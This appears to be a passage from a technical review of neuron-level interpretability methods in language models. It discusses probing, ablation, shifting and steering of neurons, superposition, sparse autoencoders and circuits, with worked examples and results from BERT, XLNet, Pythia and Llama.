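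For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking succeeded 37% of the time. The model's total error rate was 49%, so about three quarters of the errors were the intended kind. Zeroing the same 50 neurons gave a success rate of 0% and an error rate of 1%.

In most cases, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be zeroed without raising the error rate. Once errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and with 600 to 700 neurons zeroed it mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing those from the top.

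These results show the difference between neurons being sufficient for a probe and being sufficient for the model itself. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of M-BERT's 768 final-layer neurons were enough for a Gaussian probe. But the model can't produce sensible words from the 68 to 168 neurons left after zeroing 600 to 700.

The model may have withstood zeroing partly because its task was easy. Antverg and Belinkov didn't hide any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word that was in its input. Zeroing might have done more damage if the model had to predict a hidden word from its context.

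### The weakest ranking for probes did best

Probeless usually came last of the three rankings when Antverg and Belinkov evaluated them with probes, but it worked best for shifting. They recorded the success rate at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much. Across 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer in M-BERT, Probeless had the highest rate in 19 and the linear ranking in five. The greedy Gaussian ranking, the best for small probes, never came first. Probeless also tended to need fewer neurons. In XLM-R, Probeless came first in only 11 cases and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties.

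Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses. However, the way the test works may favour Probeless. Shifting moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two class averages. For an attribute with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by exactly that difference, so it selects the neurons that shifting moves furthest. The reversed Probeless ranking had no effect on the output, but its top neurons have the smallest differences, so shifting hardly moves them. Moving every neuron by the same number of standard deviations would give a fairer comparison.

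How to interpret a successful shift also depends on its size. With *β* = 8, the top-ranked neuron moves eight times the distance between the class averages. In the four-neuron model, the class averages of A are 2 apart. For a singular subject, shifting A by that distance changes it from 1 to −1, which cancels B and leaves a score of 0. Shifting A twice as far changes it to −3, which gives a score of −2, and the model writes "are".

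A large shift can therefore override a neuron's duplicates, which is why shifting can work where zeroing fails. The shift shows that the model uses A, but A is never −3 in ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the model normally depends on it.

### Deleting neurons leaves their duplicates

When zeroing the selected neurons has no effect, the model may not need the information, or it may be getting it from elsewhere. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) proposes checking this by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion. Jiang deleted the direction that a probe had found (the weighted combination of neurons it relied on), and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, even after Jiang deleted every direction the original probe used.

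If a new probe recovers accuracy after the selected neurons are deleted, the information is still there, so the model's performance after the deletion can't show whether the model used it. Even a large drop in performance is inconclusive, because the deletion may have damaged something else.

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the directions it finds. When compared with deleting the same number of random directions, this method reversed the earlier conclusion and showed that representations that had seemed to have no effect accounted for most of the task performance. In every pretrained model studied, the layer where a variable was easiest to read differed from the layer where deleting it did the most damage. The method deletes only information that a linear probe can read, so a nonlinear copy could remain.

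### Swapping values in a probe's input

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* uses the term "activation patching" for a different kind of experiment. It took the [CLS] activations of a human-written text from all 12 layers and replaced the values of the 53 to 92 selected neurons with those from a machine-written text. It then checked whether a probe on all 9,216 neurons changed its prediction from "human" to "machine". It also made the opposite swap.

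Both texts always came from the same domain, such as news or book summaries, so a difference in subject matter couldn't cause the change. The experiment repeated each swap with 20 random pairings of texts and, as a control, with 20 random sets of equally many neurons. The table shows how often the probe's answer changed:

| Generator | Human to machine, selected | Human to machine, random | Machine to human, selected | Machine to human, random |
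|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.65% | 0.07% |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 2.41% | 0.33% |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 1.36% | 0.17% |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 1.35% | 0.14% |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.92% | 0.08% |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 5.74% | 0.77% |

Swapping the selected neurons changed the probe's prediction 7 to 16 times as often as swapping random ones. In one example, replacing 62 values raised the probe's estimate that a human-written news article was machine-written from 0.7% to 65.4%. The paper calls the selected neurons sufficient to drive the probe's predictions, but more than 90% of predictions didn't change when they were swapped. It attributes the low rates of change to the more than 9,000 neurons that weren't swapped.

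This experiment tests the probe rather than BERT, because it edits BERT's stored activations and gives them to the probe without running BERT's later layers on the changed values. An edited vector can therefore combine a changed value in layer 3 with layer 4 values computed from the original layer 3 value.

For a linear probe, one can calculate the effect of a swap directly. If *w<sub>j</sub>* is the probe's weight on neuron *j*, the swap changes the score by

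> Σ<sub>*j*∈*S*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* (*donor<sub>j</sub>* − *target<sub>j</sub>*)

The selection procedure picked neurons that help a linear probe separate the two kinds of text, so this sum should be larger for them than for random neurons. BERT also wasn't trained to detect machine-written text and doesn't output a label for it, so the study includes no BERT behaviour that could depend on these neurons.

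### Selecting neurons to change behaviour

Ke and colleagues changed the behaviour of running models. Steering the neurons with the largest weights in their tool-use probe had an effect statistically indistinguishable from steering control neurons (*p* = 0.238). They had more success with neurons chosen by how much each adds to the residual stream.

Pushing these neurons in one direction reduced the rate at which Qwen3-4B called nonexistent tools from 53.4% to 0%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 88.6%. As a control, pushing the same number of random neurons in each layer gave a rate of 58.0%, slightly higher than with no intervention. Neither direction changed how often the model gave a tool incorrect arguments, although a probe could detect those errors.

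Neurons selected by a probe can sometimes control behaviour too. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) steered three hidden-state coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B to make it decline to answer ambiguous questions. With these three steered, the model declined 52.0% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 58.2% with the probe's top 100 coordinates steered. None of the three strategies the paper compared used random neurons, a control that mattered in the hallucination-neuron experiments described earlier.

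### Neuron circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without using a probe. It selects neurons by their estimated effect on the model's own output.

The main task was subject–verb agreement. Each example pairs two sentence beginnings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which need different verb forms. The measure of behaviour, *m*, is how much higher the model scores the correct form than the other. For each neuron *v*, Arora and colleagues estimate its contribution as

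> (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x′*)) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

where *x* is the original input and *x′* is its partner. The first factor is how much the neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the second is how sensitive the output is to that neuron. They compute the sensitivity with a method called RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers for the input in question. They average the contributions over 300 training pairs and keep the neurons with the highest values.

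To test a circuit *C*, they run the original model on held-out pairs with every feed-forward neuron outside *C* held at its average. The attention blocks continue to work. Writing *M* for the complete model and ∅ for a model with all of these neurons at their averages, they calculate

> faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))
>
> completeness = (*m*(*M* without *C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

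A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the behaviour by itself, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour. In the four-neuron model, the circuit {A, B} is perfect, while A alone scores 0.5 on both measures. C alone has a faithfulness of 0 and a completeness of 1, the worst possible scores, even though a probe on C is 100% accurate.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. In these circuits, the same neuron counts separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be below 200.

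Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers developed SAEs for language models largely because they expected individual neurons to be too hard to interpret.

With integrated gradients, an older way of estimating contributions, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features to work equally well. With RelP, this difference in size disappeared. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an SAE only approximates the model's activations.

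The type of neuron made a much larger difference. Circuits made from the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made from the neurons inside the block. Circuits made from residual stream coordinates, which the BERT studies call "neurons", were also larger. This fits the first section's argument that feed-forward neurons are more likely than residual stream coordinates to have individual roles.

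Arora and colleagues also examined how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 257 neurons with large contributions and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, using automatically generated descriptions of what activates each neuron. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the sixth, for the general concept of a state, did not. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

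### What each kind of evidence supports

"Sufficient" means different things for a probe and a circuit. A subset of neurons is sufficient for a probe if a newly trained probe can work from it, whereas a circuit is sufficient if the model's existing later layers can produce the behaviour while the other candidate neurons are held at their averages. The circuit can't be retrained to adapt, but the attention blocks and the average values also help produce the behaviour.

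| Result for a set of neurons | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A new probe on the set is accurate | The label is readable from the set | Whether the model reads it |
| Zeroing the set changes nothing | The model can manage without these neurons on the tested inputs | Whether it normally uses them, or needs the information |
| Zeroing the set does more harm than zeroing random neurons | The output depends on these neurons | Whether it depends on them for the label in question |
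| Shifting the set changes the attribute but not the lemma | Later layers respond to the attribute through these neurons | How much they rely on them at ordinary values |
| Swapping the set's values changes a frozen probe's answer | The probe relies on these neurons | Anything about the model's later layers |
| A circuit has high faithfulness and low completeness | These neurons carry most of what the candidate neurons contribute to the behaviour | Whether the same neurons matter on other kinds of input |

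Dalvi and colleagues found subsets of neurons in BERT and XLNet, but all the evidence for these subsets comes from newly trained probes, so it supports only the claim in the table's first row.

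## What does the size of a subset say about how information is encoded?

Researchers have at least three accounts of how a network represents a property of its input, and a small subset of neurons that preserves probe accuracy can be consistent with any of them.

### Dedicated neurons, repetition and directions

In one account, a few neurons are dedicated to the property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call such an encoding "focal" and its opposite "dispersed", by analogy with terms from neuroscience. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature, meaning a property of the input that most people would recognize. A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features.

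Another explanation is that the network repeats the same information in many neurons. Dalvi and colleagues consider neural networks inherently redundant because they are distributed by design. They attribute further redundancy to pretrained models having more parameters than they need, and to training choices that make different parts of a model learn similar things.

In the remaining account, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The combination may include one neuron, a handful or all of them. One reason to expect this, according to Gurnee and colleagues, is that a transformer mostly adds and multiplies vectors, so a later layer can read a combination of neurons as easily as a single one.

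Superposition is the stronger claim that activations represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference. Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from experiments on toy models that Elhage and others published in 2022. In those models, the most important features had their own dimensions and the rarer ones shared dimensions. Superposition forces neurons to be polysemantic, but they can also be polysemantic without it, for example if a layer with 768 neurons represents 768 features or fewer along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

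The accounts make different predictions about selected neurons, random neurons and rotated activations. A random rotation replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all of them, while preserving every distance and angle. A linear probe on the full set can be as accurate as before because it can undo the rotation, which a probe on a subset can't do.

| Account | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | After a random rotation |
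|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons | Very few are enough | Near chance unless the draw includes a dedicated neuron | A probe needs many more |
| Repetition | Few are enough | Nearly as good as the top-ranked ones | Few are still enough |
| A direction spread over all neurons | Accuracy rises slowly | About the same slow rise | Accuracy still rises slowly |
| A direction involving a handful of neurons | One is often not enough, but several are | Much worse than the top-ranked ones | A probe needs many more |

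The average accuracy of random subsets may not show whether information is in one neuron or spread across many. Suppose a layer has 768 independent, normally distributed neurons and the label is the sign of one of them. A random half of the layer includes that neuron half the time, so the probe's accuracy is either 100% or 50%, with an average of 75%. If the layer's activations are randomly rotated, almost every random half gives about 75%. The average is the same in both cases, so only the variation in accuracy between subsets distinguishes them.

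Rotation can also shrink a subset under the repetition account. In the earlier example of 100 equally informative neurons, a random rotation would typically reduce the number needed from 15 to 2 or 3, because it makes some coordinates more informative than others.

### One direction, 762 neurons

The choice of axes can change the size of a subset from nearly the whole layer to one neuron. Suppose the 768 neurons are again independent, with a standard normal distribution, and the label is now the sign of their sum. The best probe on *k* neurons adds them up and uses the sign of the result. The partial sum has variance *k*, the full sum has variance 768, and their covariance is *k*, so their correlation is

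> *ρ* = *k* / √(*k* × 768) = √(*k*/768)

Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation *ρ* have opposite signs with probability arccos(*ρ*)/π. The probe's accuracy is therefore

> Acc(*k*) = 1 − arccos(√(*k*/768)) / π

| Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% |
| 10 | 53.6% |
| 100 | 61.8% |
| 384 | 75.0% |
| 700 | 90.4% |
| 762 | 97.2% |
| 768 | 100% |

Full-set accuracy is 100%, so the 97% standard requires 762 neurons. It doesn't matter which ones, since all sets of 762 are equally good.

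If we rotate the activations so that the first new coordinate is the sum divided by √768, the sign of that coordinate is the label, so a probe on it alone is always right. The rotated coordinates are still independent and standard normal, so no measurement of the activations alone, including correlation clustering, could distinguish them from the originals. After a random rotation, a probe would usually need about 570 coordinates, even if a search found the best ones. The number would be the same if a single neuron had originally encoded the label.

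This matters for the BERT studies because their neurons are layer-output coordinates. Apart from the effect of normalization, rotating these coordinates doesn't have to change the model's behaviour (see the first section). Two models that behave identically could therefore have sufficient subsets of very different sizes, such as one neuron and 762 neurons. Feed-forward neurons should be less affected because they can't be rotated freely.

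The same problem affects comparisons between models. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText encodes grammar more focally than M-BERT. With the best two coordinates, fastText's average normalized mutual information was 0.306, about twice M-BERT's. With 50 coordinates, the gap had shrunk to 0.053. Rotating either model's vectors could change these figures without changing the information in the full vectors, so the figures measure how well grammar lines up with each model's coordinates.

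### Five features in two neurons

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way to store more features in a vector than it has dimensions. They place *n* features at equal intervals around a circle. To read a feature, they take the dot product of the vector and that feature's direction, subtract a constant, and replace any negative result with 0.

For five features, A to E, the directions are 72° apart. With the right length for each direction, the reading for a feature is

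> max(0, 1.447 × Σ cos *θ* − 0.447)

where the sum runs over all active features and *θ* is the angle between each of them and the feature being read.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active at a time, two numbers are enough to recover all five perfectly. When A and C are both active, their readings disappear and B seems to be present instead. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely or never occur together.

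A probe needs more neurons for some of these five features than for others, even though the model encodes them all in the same way. If A lies along the first neuron's axis, a probe can separate A from the other features with the first neuron alone, and B or E with the second neuron alone. C and D each require both. Rotating the circle would change which features require both neurons. So a probe that succeeds with one neuron is not evidence against superposition.

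### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for these patterns in real models with *k*-sparse probes, linear classifiers that use at most *k* neurons. They probed the feed-forward neurons of seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 such neurons. They trained probes for more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages, two-word phrases and the occupations of people named in the text.

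They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (how many of the probe's positive answers are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the average F1 across models and features, using the best layer for each:

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
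| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron did better than eight random ones, which is hard to explain if the network repeats each feature in most of its neurons. The difference may be understated, because if the random neurons also came from the 1,024 per layer that passed the mean-difference filter described earlier, they were better than a random draw from all the neurons in the wider layers.

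Some labels needed far more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a neuron for false statements, but sparse probes did poorly at telling true from false factual sentences. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect the probe detected some kind of confusion at an unexpected word rather than a feature for falsehood.

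### Evidence for superposition in early layers

Two-word phrases such as "social security" are good candidates for superposition because there are far more of them than neurons, and only one can end at a given token, so two phrases never interfere by occurring together.

Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word followed by its second word. In the early layers, they found many individual neurons that almost perfectly separated passages ending in the phrase from the other two kinds.

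When Gurnee and colleagues recorded the same neurons on a much larger sample of text, neurons that had seemed specific to one phrase also activated on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model activated on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a still larger sample, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on parts of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

A combination of such neurons can still identify a phrase. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all activate on the phrase but otherwise tend to activate on different things. The sum of their activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other phrase in the sample. One neuron was therefore enough to distinguish the phrase from near misses, while distinguishing it from ordinary text took three.

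They also tested whether probes worked better on these neurons than on arbitrary directions. They multiplied the activations in four early layers of Pythia-1B by random matrices, making each new coordinate a random mixture of neurons, and trained single-input probes on the best coordinates. The best 50 neurons outperformed the best 50 mixtures. This is evidence against a direction spread evenly over the whole layer, which would give neurons no such advantage.

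Adding neurons reduced the probe's loss up to a certain point and then stopped helping. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. Accuracy would be less informative than loss, which also takes the probe's confidence into account. Accuracy can be nearly perfect even when a phrase is only just distinguishable from others, and a later layer would need a wider margin to avoid mistakes.

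Another sign of superposition comes from the model's weights. In the circle construction, packing in more features requires longer direction vectors and a larger subtracted constant, which rises from 0.45 for five features to 19.4 for twenty. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar combination of large input weights and large negative constants mainly in the first quarter of the layers. They caution that something other than superposition could produce this pattern, and that their construction describes storage in the residual stream more directly than computation in feed-forward neurons.

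Strictly speaking, superposition requires more features than neurons, and nobody counted the features in these layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that there must be more, since GPT-3 has roughly five million neurons and probably has information about more people than that. This is plausible, but they infer it from what the model can do rather than measuring it.

A probe may also need several neurons because the category it detects combines simpler features. A model might have separate neurons for whether a person is alive, is female and plays soccer. A probe for living female soccer players would then do poorly with one neuron and well with three, even if each neuron had only one meaning. When a category includes several kinds, such as athletes in different sports, one can test for this by checking whether only one of the neurons activates for each person. This check doesn't work for the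 soccer players, because all three neurons activate together, as they would in superposition.

### Dedicated neurons in middle layers

The best candidates for dedicated neurons were in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over whole passages and looked for neurons that indicate the passage's language, programming language or source. They found neurons that activate almost only on French text, Go code or US patents. The Go neuron activates on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use it.

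They suggest that such features are important enough to justify a neuron free of interference from other features. A passage's language also often has to be inferred from many small clues, which makes it harder to encode in neurons shared with other features than a phrase that is either present or absent.

Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting the corresponding kind of text but barely affected its predictions on other text. Removing the French neuron from the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%, while removing one neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. A probe might work well with one neuron in either model, but the larger model depends on its neuron much less.

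A probe on one neuron can be very accurate even when the neuron also responds to other features. A neuron that seemed to detect titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score. Gurnee and colleagues say that ruling out rare additional meanings is extremely difficult.

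### Does scale concentrate information?

Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models represent features with fewer neurons on average, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people could be read from fewer neurons as models grew, while the number needed for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. For some simple properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

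They propose that model size has two opposing effects on how many neurons a probe needs. Larger models learn rarer features than smaller ones do, and may dedicate neurons to them. But larger models may also divide one broad feature among several specialized neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouted words. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, although each neuron has a more precise meaning.

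Width could also contribute to the trend. The smallest Pythia model has six layers of 2,048 feed-forward neurons, and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384. A search is more likely to find a neuron that matches a label by chance when it has more neurons to choose from and takes the best score from more layers. Searching equally large random samples of neurons in each model would show how much of the trend remains.

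### Localized and distributed labels in BERT and XLNet

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) also tried to distinguish information concentrated in a few layer-output neurons from information spread across many. They studied BERT, XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo (T-ELMo) on the same four word-level tasks as the redundancy study. They ranked neurons by probe weights in the same way, but tuned the penalties for each task.

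One of their tests provides a random comparison for BERT that the redundancy study lacks. They trained a probe on all neurons, kept 20% of its inputs and set the rest to zero without retraining:

| Inputs kept | BERT, part of speech | BERT, CCG | XLNet, part of speech | XLNet, CCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.0% | 92.2% | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| Top 20% | 90.2% | 75.1% | 92.3% | 76.5% |
| Random 20% | 28.5% | 71.1% | 58.2% | 63.7% |
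| Bottom 20% | 16.9% | 59.1% | 44.6% | 62.4% |

In BERT, the top neurons beat random ones by 62 points on part-of-speech tagging but by only four on CCG supertagging. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about more complex tasks is spread more widely and is therefore more redundant. But the test shows how the original probe divided its weight among the neurons, which isn't quite the same as how BERT spreads the information. Heavier penalties could concentrate a probe's weight on fewer neurons without changing BERT, and retraining on each subset would probably narrow the gaps between top and random neurons.

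Durrani and colleagues also counted how many of the selected neurons came from each label's own list. Interjections and the word "to" had few, while plural proper nouns had many. In chunking, particles inside a phrase had few and the beginnings of verb phrases had many. The researchers suggest that words with a fixed function need fewer neurons because the model doesn't need context to classify them. But they didn't train separate probes to find out how many neurons each label needs, and the counts measure how concentrated a label's weights are.

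The size of a subset doesn't show whether its neurons specialize in particular labels. BERT and XLNet both needed about 400 neurons for part-of-speech tagging, but each label in XLNet had fewer neurons, and different labels shared fewer of them. If a task has 40 labels, for example, a subset of 400 neurons could contain ten separate neurons for each label, or it could be a common pool from which each label uses 100.

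### Sparse-autoencoder features as an alternative unit

If a model represents features along directions that mix neurons, it may be better to select directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network from the circuit experiments, can supply the candidates. Its set of features is its dictionary, and it approximates an activation vector *x* as

> *x* ≈ *b* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>j</sub>* *d<sub>j</sub>*

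where *b* is a constant vector, each *d<sub>j</sub>* is a learned direction and each *a<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of that feature. In the common TopK version, only a fixed number of features can have a nonzero strength for any given input. A probe can then take the strengths *a<sub>j</sub>* as its inputs instead of the neurons' values.

Rotating the activations doesn't affect how well an SAE can do, because one can rotate its directions with them. So the number of features a probe needs doesn't depend on the original axes the way the number of neurons does. In the circle example, an SAE that learned the five directions would give every label one feature, including C and D, which each need two neurons.

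If a small set of SAE features preserves probe accuracy, the label lies close to a few directions that the SAE found without using the labels. A small set of neurons can fail to capture such a direction if the direction involves many neurons. But features are parts of the SAE, not the language model, so a small set of them doesn't show that the model has separate units for the label. A small set of feed-forward neurons is better evidence of separate units. In the circuit experiments described earlier, with a good selection method, neurons did as well as SAE features.

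An SAE can't find every useful direction. In the example with 768 independent normal neurons, the activations have the same distribution along every direction, so training doesn't favor the direction of the sum. A probe might then need hundreds of SAE features to predict a label that depends on a single direction. An SAE also has more features than the layer has coordinates, often at least four times as many, and the larger number alone makes it more likely that some feature closely matches a label.

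### The same model can yield different dictionaries

A count of features also depends on which dictionary the SAE learned. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, *v* and *w*, and a label depends only on the amount along *v*. One SAE might learn *v* as a feature, and another might learn the two diagonals between *v* and ±*w*. Both can reconstruct the activations equally well when the diagonals' strengths are positive, but a probe needs one feature from the first dictionary and two from the second.

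In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found an extreme case of this in the residual stream. In the middle layers of ten language models, a few unusually large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points divided that direction among different sets of features.

Features were ranked by how much removing each one from the SAE's reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between directions) in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

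The TopK rule limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so it does not favor one feature along *v* over two diagonal ones. A penalty on total strength favors the single feature, because producing an amount *c* along *v* takes a strength of *c* from that feature but *c*/√2 from each of the two diagonal features, or 1.41*c* in total. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

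Removing the dominant direction before training also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features had a match. Delisle and Tan ranked features by their effect on the model, so their results don't show how stable a set chosen by a probe would be. Anyone counting the features a probe needs should still repeat the count with several SAEs.

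In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known directions. They created artificial activations in 768 dimensions, each the sum of about 60 randomly chosen directions. The directions a TopK SAE learned had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were 3,072 true directions, each equally common, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288.

If a real layer represents that many features, the number of SAE features a probe needs could reflect the SAE more than the layer. Choi and colleagues propose finding the best feature strengths for each input separately instead of predicting them in one step. This recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On activations from real vision and language models, it produced dictionaries that were 17.6% more similar across runs than the average for six SAE methods. This agreement is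 encouraging, but the true directions in a real model are unknown, and two runs can learn the same wrong ones.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful set of inputs for a probe either. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where much of the information about a label may lie. They cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who rescaled activations to have equal variance in every direction before training SAEs, which worsened reconstruction but improved sparse probing. A probe on a subset of SAE features should therefore have to match a probe on the original activations, not just a probe on the complete dictionary.

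### Comparing two models

Several choices by the researcher affect the size of a subset even when the model and the label stay the same:

| Choice | How it can change the size |
|---|---|
| Accuracy target | For CCG in BERT, Durrani and colleagues needed 1,500 neurons with a tolerance of 0.5 points and 698 with a tolerance of 2 |
| Probe | A poorly trained full-set probe lowers the accuracy that a subset has to reach |
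| Labelled data | Too few examples make the ranking noisy, and easy negative examples make fewer neurons sufficient |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model on the label can make many neurons informative, so that a few are enough |
| Layers pooled | More layers add near-copies of neurons and more weights to overfit |
| Unit | Layer-output coordinates, feed-forward neurons and SAE features give different counts |

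The comparison between BERT and XLNet depends heavily on these choices. In the redundancy study, CCG supertagging took 330 neurons in BERT and 690 in XLNet, which suggests that BERT encodes the task in about half as many. Durrani and colleagues tuned the probe's penalties for the same models and task, and the difference almost disappeared. Both models needed 1,500 neurons with the strict tolerance, while BERT needed 698 and XLNet 734 with the looser one. Their probe on all of BERT's neurons reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 89.9% in the redundancy study, so BERT's subset was held to a higher accuracy.

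Counts and percentages can also rank models differently. For part-of-speech tagging with the strict tolerance, ELMo needed 368 neurons, fewer than BERT's 400. But ELMo has only 3,072 neurons, so its subset is 12% of the model, compared with 4% for BERT. The part-of-speech information in ELMo therefore looks more concentrated than in BERT by count, but less concentrated by percentage.

A fair comparison of two models would use the same labelled examples, absolute accuracy target and penalty-tuning procedure for both. Either both models or neither should be fine-tuned, and the probes should read the same kind of neuron from the same number of layers. If one model has more neurons, the search should also be run on equal-sized random samples of neurons. Plotting accuracy against the number of neurons would keep the result from depending on one cutoff.

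Subset size can be linked to one of the three accounts only if the same plot also includes curves for random subsets and for randomly rotated activations. Suppose two models each need 300 neurons, but rotation raises the number to 600 in one and leaves it at 300 in the other. Only the first model's neurons line up with the label better than arbitrary directions do, and this difference can't be seen from the original counts alone.
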